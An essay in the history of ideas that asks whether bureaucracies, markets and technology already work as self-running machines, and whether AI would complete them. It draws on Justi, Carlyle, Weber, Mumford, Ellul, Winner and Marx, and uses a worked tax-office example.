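# Are modern societies already machines, and would AI complete them?

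## What it means to call a society a machine

Since the eighteenth century, many writers have described the modern state, and later the factory, the firm and the market, as machines. The full claim is that these institutions work by fixed rules, keep themselves running and use people as parts, so the wishes of the people inside them explain little of what the institutions do. Philosophers, economists and student radicals have all made some version of this claim. Most meant it as a complaint, though its first German supporters meant it as praise.

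The claim that society is a machine is much older than the computer. Artificial intelligence has revived it because offices and markets process information, and until recently they could do so only with people. Software that can read files and draft letters raises the question of whether people were ever more than the best component available. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems. A market, for instance, gathers scattered knowledge of what people want and what is scarce, and turns it into prices that guide production. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* groups language models with markets and bureaucracies. It dates the "Singularity", the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's word for the moment when machine intelligence exceeds ours, to the Industrial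 Revolution. e-flux's *Do Androids Dream of AGI?* raises the worry that an already technocratic society will come under the full control of automated systems that are nowhere near perfect.

### Four claims under one word

People who call an institution a machine may mean any of the following.

1. It operates by rule, and one person can replace another in it without changing what it produces. An organisation like this is a *mechanical apparatus*.
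2. It keeps itself going, by renewing its own staff, money and procedures.
3. Nobody steers it.
4. It could do without people.

The word "machine" suggests all four claims at once, which is probably why writers conflate them. The word "technology" has broadened in a similar way. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) points out that a 1909 dictionary confined it to the industrial arts, while its 1961 successor extended it to all the means by which a people supplies itself with material goods. When a word is that broad, readers can easily take an argument for one claim as support for the others.

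An institution can operate by rule without keeping itself going. In an invented tax office, clerks receive returns, check them against employers' reports, apply a schedule of rates and send out bills. The office operates by rule, because two clerks with the same file should arrive at the same bill, and taxpayers notice nothing when one clerk replaces another. *Machine, organism and language* (Pasquinelli, 2026) takes a matching definition of a mechanism from the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, in which the elements work independently and equivalent elements can replace them. If parliament had set up this office to collect a single war levy, the clerks would be just as interchangeable, but the office would not keep itself going, because it would close when the last bill was paid.

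If the office becomes permanent, part of the revenue pays the salaries, a personnel department recruits and trains staff, and managers whose careers depend on the office argue for its budget every year. It will probably outlast everyone who works there. Although the office now sustains itself, people still control it, because parliament sets the rates and a minister who wants a different tax can get one through the ordinary procedure.

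An institution can also lose its steering while still needing people. Suppose that over forty years, exemptions to a tax code pile up and each amendment repairs damage done by an earlier one. Ministers sign what officials draft, and officials draft what is practicable under the existing code. Eventually, nobody's intention explains the code as a whole, yet tax collection would soon stop if the clerks stayed at home. A market is a clearer example because nobody sets the price of bread, but there would be no price without buyers and sellers.

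The claims are also not successive stages. Suppose software takes over every task in the office, and the minister can change the rate in an afternoon because no reluctant department stands in the way. The office then runs without clerks, but one person, the minister, has more control over it than before. Nor is it entirely "without people", since it may still need engineers and certainly needs taxpayers with incomes.

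Work is easier to automate when it follows rules. On Pasquinelli's reading, Adam Smith, the computing pioneer Charles Babbage and Karl Marx agreed that the design of a machine copies a division of labour that workers had already made routine. When clerks each perform one small, fixed step, their routine in effect serves as the specification for a machine to replace them. But some steps may not be fixed in this way, and no one may be willing to pay to automate those that are.

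People can also mistake an opaque institution for one that nobody steers. DeLong recalls the official in Kafka's castle and the citizen facing a faceless state, and he argues that such systems are unaccountable because they are impersonal and large. Someone who cannot find anyone responsible for a decision has good evidence that the institution works by rule and hides its workings, but much weaker evidence that nobody steers it, since the people who do may be out of reach.

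### Feedback, and what a thermostat leaves open

Institutions that keep themselves going often rely on *feedback*, an arrangement in which the result of a process returns as one of its inputs. The standard simple example is a room thermostat. Someone sets it to 20 degrees. When its sensor reads below 20, a switch turns the heater on. The room warms, the reading rises, and the switch turns the heater off. If someone opens a window, the heater runs longer, so the room stays near 20 all winter without anyone watching it.

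A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees, but a person chose that temperature. BBVA OpenMind's *The Past Decade and Future of AI’s Impact on Society* makes a similar distinction, saying that a thermostat is intelligent on a broad definition because it can perceive and respond to temperature, but that a mechanical one cannot modify its own intelligence.

The tax office could contain a loop like this. Suppose the treasury sets a revenue target, and the rules require more audits whenever receipts fall below it. When receipts fall, audits rise, nervous taxpayers pay what they owe, and audits decline again. An observer who saw only the steady receipts might think the office had its own goal of collecting that amount, but the treasury set the goal. If a formula that tracks public spending replaced the target, someone would still have to choose the formula.

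The opposite inference is also unsafe, because a steady level does not prove that somebody chose it. A pond with a sloping outlet holds its level because more water runs off as it rises, even if nobody picked the height. The size of a ministry might settle in a similar way. When an institution returns to its old state after every disturbance, a person may have set the target, the institution may in some sense have set its own, or the level may have resulted from the arrangement without any target. Feedback is compatible with all three, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

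### Justi's machine and Carlyle's

The writers who first made the comparison systematic assumed that someone was operating the machine. Francis Bacon called states "great engines" in 1605, and Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) with a mechanical state. Anter's *Max Weber's Theory of the Modern State* (2014) credits Johann Heinrich Gottlob von Justi (1717–1771) with first offering the image as a description of fact. Justi was a cameralist, one of the German writers on administration and state finance who often served as officials. He wrote in a 1761 collection that nothing is "more like a machine than a state with a well-organised and prudent government".

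This machine had an operator and a purpose, the happiness of the people. *To the Uttermost Parts of the Earth* (2021), a history of legal thought, describes how theorists of the time cast the ruler as the manager of the state-machine, who ran it according to a science of natural law. Historians have usually counted Justi among the ideologues of unlimited monarchy, reasoning that a machine meets the fewest obstacles when a single will directs it. Nokkala (2009), in *The Machine of State in Germany*, disagrees, because Justi admired England's mixed government and never ruled out a complex machine with separate powers that balance one another.

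Scholars disagree about how closely real states resembled this machine. Anter thinks the ideal matched a state that was already becoming mechanical and bureaucratic. His clearest case is Prussia under Frederick the Great, and he cites the poet Novalis, who thought no state ran more like a factory. The historian Andre Wakefield (2009) is much harsher about the cameralists. He argues that their writings were deeply dishonest, pretending to speak openly about the most secret affairs of state, and that the results were usually disastrous when they tried their ideas in practice. If Wakefield is right, Justi's sentence is good evidence that officials promoted this ideal, but poor evidence that German states in 1761 operated by rule, let alone ran themselves.

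The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle extended the idea of the machine from government to people's habits of mind. In *Signs of the Times*, an 1829 essay in the *Edinburgh Review*, he named his period the "Mechanical Age". He had steam engines and power looms in view, but his complaint was that "Men are grown mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand." He wrote that a man with a truth to speak could no longer just speak it, but had to call a public meeting, appoint committees, issue prospectuses and eat a public dinner. Teaching, in his account, had become a business to conduct in bulk "with such intellect as comes to hand", which makes teachers as replaceable as clerks. The discontented saw government as a "taxing-machine" and the contented saw it as a "machine for securing property", and both expected salvation from adjusting the machine or leaving it alone.

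Carlyle did not, however, believe that society was a machine. He granted that much of government is mechanical, but he thought the fashionable doctrine that circumstances do everything and one man's force does nothing rested on "little more than a metaphor". In his view, the metaphor was harmless until people took it literally, after which they could not dismiss it at will. The chains were "of our own forging", and he thought people could break them. Part of this argument holds without his religion. The belief that nobody can steer society may help make itself true, because people who hold it stop trying. His evidence is his own impression of his times, and he conceded that he was drawing only half the picture.

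### Two senses of "autonomous"

Justi's machine needed a prince, but by the early twentieth century the sociologist Max Weber was describing officials as links in a machine that never stops. Later writers used the word "autonomous" in two senses. In the weak sense, an institution is autonomous if it maintains itself, as the permanent tax office does. In the strong sense, it also sets its own next steps, so that no person's intention explains its course. The term *autonomous system* properly applies to the strong case.

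Even the weak sense fits a living thing better than it fits a clock. The early modern mechanism, as Pasquinelli describes it, needs an external force to set it moving. In 1790, Immanuel Kant contrasted it with the organism, which he defined as "cause and effect of itself", with parts that depend on and reproduce one another. Interchangeable parts are therefore a feature of mechanisms and self-renewal is a feature of organisms, so a writer who ascribes both to a ministry is no longer using "machine" in its ordinary sense.

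Strong autonomy also requires more than the absence of anyone in control. Nobody steers a drifting raft, but it doesn't steer itself either, and the same may be true of the forty-year tax code. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes roughly this view of institutions. It holds that markets and bureaucracies have nothing that could reasonably be called intentionality, although people have regularly treated them as intelligent agents with good or bad intentions. A claim of strong autonomy therefore requires evidence that the institution itself, as distinct from its members, selects among courses of action, and not only that its members cannot stop it.

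### The completion claim and its rivals

The *completion claim* is that AI would only finish a process that bureaucracies, markets and technologies began. On this view, institutions have long followed rules, sustained themselves and been outside anyone's control. People remained parts of them because nothing else could do the work, and AI removes that reason for keeping them. *Automate the C-Suite*, in The Ideas Letter, makes a version of this claim, saying that capitalism's own rationality "has become manifest in AI". According to Publishers Weekly's review, the political scientist David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) presents AI as extending a mechanical and impersonal way of life that states and corporations already impose.

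This position holds only if several separate claims are all true. If somebody has been steering society all along, AI may give that person a better instrument, but there is no self-running process for it to complete. Even DeLong, who stresses continuity and calls AI the latest iteration of a much older pattern, adds that the new systems are fast, adaptive and potentially autonomous. If "autonomous" here means self-directing, that would be a large exception to the continuity he describes.

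One rival view holds that AI is a break from the past. Carvalho (2025) lists four features that could set it apart from earlier rounds of automation: it automates cognitive tasks, scales globally, serves general purposes and matters to national security. He explores an outcome in which AI radically concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but he calls this a tail risk. The security writer Bruce Schneier draws a broader contrast in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026). He opens by saying that AI lets people do cognitive work outside their bodies at scale for the first time, a claim to which one of his readers promptly objected. Whether this is a first depends largely on how one describes older institutions. If a market computes, as DeLong says, then cognitive work was being done beyond any single person's head long ago. But the market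 did that work through the minds of buyers and sellers, and a ministry did it through its clerks. On the break view, people had influence over institutions because institutions depended on them for this work, and an AI that ended that dependence would change what sort of thing an institution is.

The other rival view is that the machine is only a metaphor. Kant compared a despotic state to a handmill, but added that the two things are not alike, only the rules by which we reflect on them. LSE Business Review's *The new Leviathan is an autonomous digital machine* (2021) describes a more practical modern version. When enthusiasts announce digital systems that run themselves, sceptics reply that someone has to write the code, watch it, fix its bugs and decide whose interests it serves. Even the best-known call to stop the machine acknowledged that people were in charge of it. At Berkeley in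 December 1964, Winner heard a speaker urge students to throw their bodies on the gears and then tell them to send a message to "the people who run it, to the people who own it".

Someone can hold this view and still grant that offices work by rule, or believe in a break. Schneier's remedies, for example, include taxing profits and enforcing antitrust law, which makes sense only if people can still direct companies and governments. But defenders of this view have to name the people who run the machine and account for cases like the forty-year tax code, where everyone who signed something can truthfully say they did not choose the result.

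## The case that bureaucracy and technology run themselves

Three twentieth-century writers turned the image of society as a machine into an argument. Max Weber (1864–1920) based his on the way offices work, the American historian Lewis Mumford on the building of the pyramids, and the French social theorist Jacques Ellul on the spread of efficient methods into every part of life. All three thought people had built something that now trapped them, but Weber and Mumford allowed that somebody might operate it.

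### Weber's living machine

Weber's account, in the chapter of *Economy and Society* known in English as *Bureaucracy*, begins with an office that has fixed duties and employs only people with set qualifications. Rules limit both the commands an official may give and the means he may use to enforce them. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) adds a hierarchy of superiors and subordinates, written procedures, a clear division of labour and full-time officials who owe their posts to training and performance. Officials also work from files, so knowledge stays in the office when someone retires.

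An office with these features is a mechanical apparatus, and its officials are as interchangeable as the clerks in the tax office. A firm can calculate in advance what such an office will do, which Weber thought modern business required. *Weberian Bureaucracy* warns that Weber's readers, not Weber, made "bureaucracy" a synonym for traditional administration. His list is an *ideal type*, a deliberately pure model for comparison with real offices, so a ministry whose clerks bend the rules doesn't refute him. But the list alone can't show how mechanical any actual ministry is.

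Weber did think real offices were moving towards the model, because offices that fit it perform better. In *Economy and Society*, he wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy compares with other organisations as machine production compares with production without machines. The bureaucracy is faster, more precise, more continuous and cheaper. According to *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, he had told a Vienna conference in 1909 that no machinery in the world was as precise or as cheap as this "human machine". In the part of the debate translated as *Max Weber on Social Bureaucratization*, he said that each worker becomes a small cog and learns to ask only how to become a bigger one.

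By 1918 Weber was mainly concerned with the permanence of bureaucracy. In an essay on parliament and government in Germany, collected in his *Political Writings*, he claimed that no bureaucracy had ever disappeared after gaining sole dominance, unless the culture supporting it disappeared too. He expected modern bureaucracy to be even harder to remove, because its officials are trained specialists and people depend on their work for their most basic needs. Chinese mandarins, by contrast, had a literary education, and Egyptian officials followed custom. He thought abolishing private capitalism would not help, since state and private bureaucracies kept each other in check and nationalisation would merge them. He pointed to the Prussian state mines and railways, whose workers lived much as workers in private firms did but had no authority to turn to against their employer.

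The phrase "living machine" comes from this essay, where it describes bureaucracy. Weber called a lifeless machine "congealed spirit", meaning that someone's thinking is fixed in it, which he thought let it govern a factory worker's day. A bureaucracy is made of people, and it fixes thinking in regulations, areas of responsibility and a hierarchy of obedience. Together, he wrote, the two machines were making the housing of a future serfdom. He added that people would perhaps have to submit to it, but only if they came to treat good administration by officials as the one value that decides how they run their affairs.

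Weber makes a good case that a bureaucracy is hard to abolish. His argument rests on how badly everyone needs the officials, so it gives no reason to think a bureaucracy could run without people. It also leaves open who decides what the bureaucracy does. Weber observed in *Economy and Society* that a bureaucracy will work for anyone who gains control of it, so an occupying enemy need only replace the top officials. If he is right, a bureaucracy can be nearly indestructible and still serve whoever controls it.

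### Casing or cage

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), Weber argued that the Puritan belief in steady work in a calling as a religious duty helped bring modern capitalism into being. Once capitalism rested on mechanical foundations, in his view, it no longer needed that belief. Later generations have to work the way the Puritans wanted to. A manufacturer who loses his faith must still match his rivals' costs, and his employees must still arrive on time.

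Weber took his image for this from the Puritan minister Richard Baxter, who said care for worldly goods should lie on the saint's shoulders like a light cloak. Weber wrote that the cloak had become a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a casing as hard as steel. *The "iron cage"* (2024) reconstructs the reading of Baxter behind Weber's phrase. As Douglass (2016) notes in *"Shell as Hard as Steel" (Or, "Iron Cage")*, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons chose "iron cage", the version most English readers know, when he translated the book.

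A cage confines people but otherwise leaves them as they were. Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, reads Weber's shell as something that remakes the person inside it. If capitalism is a cage, we should expect to find people who want to get out, but if it is a shell, people may have lost the wish to live differently when it formed, so their contentment isn't evidence against the claim. Baehr's reading is probably closer to what Weber meant, but it makes the claim much harder to test.

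### Mumford's pyramid builders

Weber used ancient Egypt as a comparison, while Mumford thought the machine was invented there. In *The First Megamachine*, Mumford insisted that calling the pyramid builders a machine was "no idle play on words". He used the engineer Franz Reuleaux's definition of a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with a special function, that operates under human control to transmit motion and perform work.

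The parts were skilled craftsmen and a large force of labourers drafted from the farms every three months. They hauled stone on sledges, raised it with ramps and levers, and built a pyramid about 755 feet along each side and 481 feet high, whose sides differ in length by less than eight inches. Mumford estimated the whole *megamachine*'s power at 100,000 manpower, or roughly 10,000 horsepower. He thought the definition fitted even better because the organisation had reduced its men to their "bare mechanical elements".

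The controls were human as well. The king gave the order and punished disobedience with torture, mutilation or death. Priests supplied organised knowledge, such as astronomy and the calendar, and kept it secret because nobody would have believed they were infallible if everyone could check their errors. Scribes, messengers and gang bosses formed what Mumford called the "transmission gear". Their job was to carry commands beyond the reach of the king's voice without altering them. In *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)* (1970), Mumford placed this human machine among the inventions of the fourth millennium BC, along with written records and organised conquest.

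Mumford's evidence is weaker than his definition. He argued largely from the finished work, saying that anything this precise could only have come from a machine. Precision on this scale requires planning, skill and discipline, but it doesn't show that the men had stopped using their own judgement. Crews on one pyramid left names such as "Vigorous Gang" in red ochre on the blocks. Mumford cited these names to show that the crews' leaders could read orders, but the names could just as well be a sign of team pride.

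Even if he is right about the workers, his machine had an operator. Reuleaux's definition of a machine includes human control, and Mumford wrote that without royal power the machine "went dead". Soon after the Great Pyramids were built, a revolt broke Egypt apart for centuries. The organisation was fragile because its parts were people who could die, resist or stop believing in the king.

In his 1964 essay *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford argued that mechanisation, automation and cybernetic control remove this weakness by freeing such a system from its dependence on human parts, which can disobey and have purposes of their own. Power shovels and bulldozers could do the work of the hauling gangs. In *The First Megamachine*, he compared the Pentagon's scientists and computers to the priests who once advised the king. His view is an early form of the completion claim, since he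 held that human agents had passed down the royal machine for some 5,000 years before modern technology gave it an impersonal form.

He did not think the replacement was complete, however. He wrote that automated factories and computer-run plants conceal the people who remain essential to them. He also worried that without "serious responsible work" man gradually loses his grip on reality, in a passage that *Tool-Users vs. Homo Sapiens and the Megamachine* (2016) quotes. He did not treat the outcome as settled, since he warned of worse than the Pyramid Age "unless our own civilization learns to control" processes that had so far worked unconsciously.

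### Why each technical step seems forced

Ellul's argument does not depend on a king. *From Essentialism to Constructivism* presents him as making explicit a link between rationalisation and technology that Weber had left open, although Weber came close to it when he paired the living machine with the dead one. Ellul's subject is *technique*, which includes methods of administration and persuasion as well as engineering. In *The Technological Society*, he granted that a modern engineer who improves a motor thinks just as Archimedes did, but he thought technique's relation to society had changed. In his account, methods used to be few, local and subordinate to religion or custom. Since the eighteenth century, they have multiplied until technique has become "an independent reality with which we must reckon".

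Ellul's argument begins with automatic choice. Someone compares two methods, finds that one yields more for the same effort, and adopts it. In a passage Winner quotes, Ellul says the person is only "a device for recording effects and results". He can choose only the more efficient method, and a machine could do that. The choice seems forced because the measurement appears to leave nothing to decide.

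Ellul next describes self-augmentation, the tendency of technique to grow without anyone planning it. He compares it to counting, because you can always add 1 to any number. A particular method may meet a barrier, as aircraft did at the speed of sound, but he sees no limit for the whole body of methods unless an entire society collapses. Each advance provides material for further advances and creates problems that seem to call for another technical solution. For instance, techniques use up natural resources, so people need new techniques to make up for the loss.

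The methods also join into a single system. Local electricity networks can stay separate for a time, but this raises costs and makes the lines awkward to route, and eventually all the engineers demand interconnection. Large networks need plans that fit together, and Ellul thought only the state could supervise this. Once the methods depend on one another, a society can't easily keep the ones it likes and discard the rest.

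Ellul used "universality" to mean that technique spreads to every country and every activity. Opinion polling shows how this can happen outside the factory. A poll turns opinions into statistics and drops whatever it can't count. Winner recalls a researcher who asked about his attitudes to the gas company. Winner had no particular view of its employees, but he had strong views on the private ownership of utilities, which the questionnaire had no place for. A manager who relies on such surveys sees only the opinions they can record, and so has little reason to consult the public in any other way.

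Ellul concludes that technique "has become autonomous", meaning that it follows its own standard and neither morality nor politics can correct it from outside. People still speak of happiness, liberty and justice, but he thinks they have stopped asking what these ideals require and argue only about means. A minister who rejects the experts' answer then has to defend being inefficient. Ellul grants that a society can accept or reject technique, but holds that a society that accepts it must also accept its laws.

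In Ellul's own account, the early history looks much less automatic. He lists five conditions for technique to take off: a long period of preparation, population growth, a suitable economy, a society loose enough to change, and a "clear technical intention". In England, people developed techniques because they were profitable. Henry Cort's improved ironmaking method spread partly because he supplied the Admiralty, which wanted better ships. Ellul thought Germany and Russia may have had great inventions in the same period, but rigid social orders kept people from applying them. For a long time, then, whether a method spread depended on what merchants, officials and churches wanted or would allow.

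Ellul could answer, as Weber did about the Puritans, that people's intentions started the process but it now continues without them. He would then have to show when those intentions stopped mattering. Yet, on Winner's reading, he concedes that people desire, think and decide at every step, and that technique advances only by satisfying social needs. His complaint is that adapting to technique has corrupted their decisions. That may be true, but people would still be making those decisions. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it unjust to label Ellul a doomsayer, because his apparent pessimism reads differently alongside his other writings and spiritual commitments.

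### When the means choose the ends

Winner drew on Mumford and Ellul, and turned the argument into something closer to a hypothesis, which he called *reverse adaptation*, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He thought large technical systems rarely fit the ordinary picture of tool use, in which a person has an aim, picks a suitable tool and judges the result by the aim. In his view, most people enter the process at only one point, usually as consumers of the product.

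In his example from schools, a mass examination tests only what pupils can express as pencil marks in boxes, because a computer can score those. Pupils and teachers learn what the examination rewards. Schools had wanted to measure education, but they began to adjust it to suit the examination. An official of the College Board, which ran the American entrance tests, reported teachers' warning that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests did not require it.

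Winner found the same reversal in whole organisations. A large firm can escape the market by buying its suppliers or signing long contracts, and it can influence the agency meant to regulate it. After NASA put men on the moon, it proposed shuttles, planetary missions and space colonies. Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the country should not break up the aerospace team. In the 1970s, power companies warned of an energy crisis while spending millions to advertise appliances that used a lot of electricity. The permanent tax office would be a milder case if officials began to favour taxes that their existing software could collect.

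Winner denied that "the car literally drives itself" and said only that the relation between car and driver had become problematic. He did not claim that his account fits all large systems. He suggested checking how much of the US federal budget or consumer spending it fits, but did not do so. He also rejected Ellul's prediction that technique would end in a single centre under the state, because he thought several large systems, each pursuing its own survival, would probably have the power and inclination to resist.

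These cases are good evidence that an organisation's original purpose can stop explaining what it does, but weaker evidence that nobody's purpose explains it. After the moon landings, engineers, contractors and whole cities wanted the work to continue, and sociologists who criticise technological determinism would begin their explanation with these groups. Winner wrote of what the "system" seeks, and explained that he meant an attribute of the whole, with people thinking inside it. A reader can accept his description of NASA without concluding that NASA had a will separate from that of the people involved.

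### Efficient for whom, and by what measure

Ellul's argument depends most on the inference that if each step is efficient, no one chooses. But efficiency is a ratio of output to input, so someone must first decide what counts as each. In Ellul's own example, a man gives up a method that is excellent "from some point of view" because it is less efficient from another. He can compare the methods only once he has a point of view, which measurement can't supply.

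Suppose, for example, that the tax office can process returns quickly, at 2 euros each with errors in 4 per cent of cases, or slowly, at 5 euros each with errors in 1 per cent. If an error costs *c* euros, the expected cost of a return is 2 + 0.04*c* by the quick method and 5 + 0.01*c* by the slow one. The two are equal when *c* is 100. If the office counts only its own correction work, at 40 euros an error, the quick method is cheaper, at 3.60 euros a return against 5.40. If it adds 110 euros for the taxpayer's trouble, an error costs 150 euros and the slow method is cheaper, at 6.50 euros against 8.00.

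Given a value for *c*, a machine could make the decision, but someone had already made the choice that mattered, which was whether to count the taxpayer's trouble. That person may have written the costing manual thirty years ago, and the clerk who compares the totals may never have heard of the question. Ellul has a serious reply, which is that if nobody remembers that *c* was open, and every office trains its staff from the same manual, the choice is out of reach in practice. Winner says that in such conditions only "an extraordinary act of will" can reopen it.

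Even so, the reply shows that people have stopped making a choice, not that technique now makes it for them. It also suggests that the people who still have influence are those who write the manual or can order a new one. An office or firm that picks a costly standard may lose out to rivals, but that pressure comes from the rivals and not from the efficiency calculation.

Efficient steps also do not necessarily add up to an efficient whole. Each amendment to the forty-year tax code may have been the most efficient fix available that year. Ellul would be right that no one chose the finished code, but only because people chose the amendments one at a time and never faced a decision about the code as a whole.

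### Weber's hope for politicians

Weber thought the advance of bureaucracy was unstoppable, but he did not conclude that nobody could direct it. In the 1918 essay, he asked how any individual freedom could survive and what could keep officials' power within limits. He thought it even more important to ask what a bureaucracy cannot do, and he answered that it cannot lead.

Weber thought that officials, like political leaders, have to show initiative and make independent decisions, but that the two differ in their responsibility. An official who gets an order he thinks wrong should object and then, if his superior insists, carry it out as though he agreed with it. In Weber's view, a politician who did that would deserve contempt, because a politician has to be able to tell his master, whether a monarch or the people, that he will resign unless he gets his way. Weber thought men with the minds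 of officials had governed Germany since Bismarck's fall in 1890, and that its political direction was poor even though its administration was among the best in the world. This complicates the view that bureaucracy runs itself, because Weber was complaining that it ran badly with nobody leading it.

Weber didn't expect the monarch to keep officials in check. A king is an amateur facing specialists, and to examine one official's work he has to rely on reports from another. Weber looked instead to a parliament with real power. A parliament that can only refuse money and pass on complaints practises what he called "negative politics", and officials tell it as little as they can. Officials have to answer to a parliament that can choose or dismiss ministers and whose committees can verify what officials tell them. Such a parliament should also attract people who want power and are good at fighting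 for it, because winning there leads to office.

The plan had an obvious difficulty, because Weber himself observed that political parties were becoming bureaucracies too, with paid staff and a minority in each party choosing the programme and the candidates. A leader would therefore have to rise through one bureaucracy to control another. Weber accepted this, and even blamed France's parliamentary troubles on its lack of bureaucratic parties. He judged leaders largely by what they did for their country's power. As examples of monarchs with real influence in a parliamentary system, he cited Edward VII for assembling a worldwide coalition and Leopold II for acquiring a giant colonial empire.

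## The case that capital runs itself

Weber thought a manufacturer who lost his faith would still have to match his rivals' costs. Karl Marx (1818–1883) had already tried to explain this pressure without referring to Puritanism. He argued that when people use money to make more money, they follow a rule that outlasts any owner. The British philosopher Nick Land has since claimed that people are only temporary hosts of this process and that AI is its outcome. But Marx's account of where profit comes from gives a reason to think capital would always need people.

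### Buying in order to sell

Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), distinguishes two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn and buys clothes with the proceeds, which Marx writes as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. A merchant starts with money. He buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. His aim is to end with more money than he started with, so Marx writes this circuit as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment. He calls the increment *surplus-value*, and money used in this way becomes *capital*.

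The peasant's exchange ends when he has the clothes he wanted. The merchant starts with money and ends with money. His £110 is still a limited sum, so any reason he had to enlarge the £100 is an equally good reason to enlarge the £110. The money stops being capital if he spends it on dinners, and if he locks it away, Marx remarks, it won't gain a farthing before doomsday. It remains capital only while he keeps putting it back into trade, so Marx concludes that the circulation of capital has "no limits".

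This argument holds only if the merchant is already aiming at expansion, a condition Marx states. A merchant who wants £500 for his daughter's dowry can stop trading once he has it. Marx would say that this man was never fully a capitalist, because Marx defines a capitalist as someone whose sole motive is to acquire more wealth in the abstract, "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". The definition is consistent, but we can't learn from it how many real owners fit it, or what keeps them pursuing more wealth.

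The formula also doesn't explain where the increment comes from. Marx finds its source in production, and in *Capital Volume II* he writes out the longer circuit M–C…P…C′–M′, in which P stands for the work done between buying and selling. Suppose a mill owner spends 100 units, 80 on cotton and machine wear and 20 on wages. In Marx's theory, the 80 reappears unchanged in the value of the cloth. The workers add new value in proportion to the hours they work, say 30, so the cloth is worth 110. The owner's profit of 10 is the 30 they added minus the 20 he paid them.

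### Value as an "automatic subject"

Over fifty years, one sum of money may repeatedly become cotton, then cloth, then a slightly larger sum of money. Its owners may die and its managers leave, but the sum persists. Marx therefore describes value as the active factor in the process, with money and commodities as forms it takes on and drops. In the standard English translation, value assumes an "automatically active character". The German wording is stronger, and *Automatic subject* (Micaloni, 2024) uses it to compare capital with a subject, meaning something that acts.

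Marxists disagree about how seriously Marx meant this. Sommer and Wolf, in *Kapital kao “automatski subjekt” i jedinstvo prikaza i kritike*, argue against Jürgen Behre and Nadja Rakowitz, who think Marx treated the automatic subject as an inverted picture of capitalism, which he dispelled by explaining it. The chapter partly supports each side. Marx writes that value "in truth" is the active factor, but he also mocks its "occult quality" of adding to itself, and he closes by calling M–C–M′ the formula of capital as it appears "prima facie within the sphere of circulation". Behre and Rakowitz seem closer to the book as a whole, since Marx goes on to argue that workers produce the increment, in which case value does not expand by its own power.

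Even on the literal reading, value is a subject only in a limited sense. People choose between cotton and wool and decide when to sell. The formula supplies only the test those decisions have to pass, which is whether more money comes back than went out. This falls short of an autonomous system in the strong sense. Still, nobody set that test for the economy as a whole, and an owner who ignores it may not remain an owner for long.

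### How free the owner is

Suppose two owners each start with 100 units of capital and earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests all his profit, so after 20 years he has 100 × 1.1²⁰, or about 673. The other spends half his profit, so his capital grows by only 5 per cent a year and reaches 100 × 1.05²⁰, or about 265. The spender's share of their combined capital has fallen from half to about 28 per cent.

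So far, nothing has forced the spender to do anything. Over the 20 years, he has spent about 165 units and still more than doubled his capital, while his rival has spent none of his profits on himself. The spender has fallen behind only relative to his rival, and he may not care about that.

The spender will have to care about falling behind if it reduces his rate of profit. Marx thought it would, because a given business needs more and more capital as production develops, and competition makes each owner feel this as "external coercive laws". After ten years, our reinvestor has about 259 units and our spender about 163. If a new machine costs 200, only the reinvestor can buy it outright, and he can then undercut the spender. Suppose this cuts the spender's profit to 4 per cent. He now earns about 6.5 units a year but is used to spending nearly 8, so he must spend less or his capital will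 shrink. He is compelled by the fall in his rate of profit, which compound growth alone doesn't cause. In a trade where small firms are as profitable as large ones, he could spend half his profit for ever. This example doesn't show how often competition eliminates owners like him.

Marx allowed owners some choice, calling the division of profit between spending and reinvestment their "deliberate act". In one of his examples, owners spend 20 per cent of their profit and reinvest the rest, which at our 10 per cent profit rate would turn 100 units into about 466 in 20 years. He also saw that owners became less frugal as they grew richer. Citing a 1795 work by a Dr Aikin, he says that a Manchester manufacturer of the early eighteenth century who served his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect his neighbours to disapprove, but that luxury had become common there by the end of the century.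 Marx thought some extravagance was a business necessity, because it showed lenders that the owner was creditworthy.

An owner can also sell the mill and retire, but the buyer will face the same competitors, so the circuit continues. In this respect the owner is as replaceable as a clerk in the tax office. But if a law made every owner pay out half his profit, both men's capital would grow at 5 per cent and neither would fall behind. The pressure on each owner comes from what the others do, so it is poor evidence that a government, or all the owners together, could not stop or slow the process.

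### Workers as conscious links

Marx had already applied the argument to the factory in notebooks of 1857–58, which editors later published as the *Grundrisse*. *Marx against Marx* dates the best-known passage to February 1858 and traces its usual title, the "Fragment on Machines", to an Italian translation of 1964. Marx writes that a worker with a hand tool supplies the skill, and the tool carries his action to the material. In a mechanised factory, the machines form an automatic system driven by "a moving power that moves itself", and the workers are merely its "conscious linkages". The machine now has the skill, while the worker tends it, guards against interruptions and keeps to its pace. The science behind its design, which he may not understand, acts on him as "an alien power".

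Mumford's megamachine also used people as parts, but a king directed it. Marx's factory is a better candidate for a machine that nobody steers, because its owner is himself under pressure from rivals. Yet Marx did not think machinery had to belong to such a system. He wrote that machines would keep their usefulness if they ceased to be capital, and that capitalism need not be the best social arrangement for using them.

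Marx even expected automation to undermine capital. In a later part of the *Grundrisse*, he argued that as industry advances, wealth depends less on hours of work and more on science and the "general intellect", a society's shared knowledge. The worker becomes a "watchman and regulator" beside the production process. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* traces the idea of a general intellect to the utopian socialist William Thompson, who argued that knowledge can become a power hostile to workers once machines have separated it from them. Marx calls capital a "moving contradiction" because owners keep reducing the labour each product requires while their wealth still consists of other people's labour time. Eventually, he thought, production for exchange breaks down, and people gain free time to develop their abilities.

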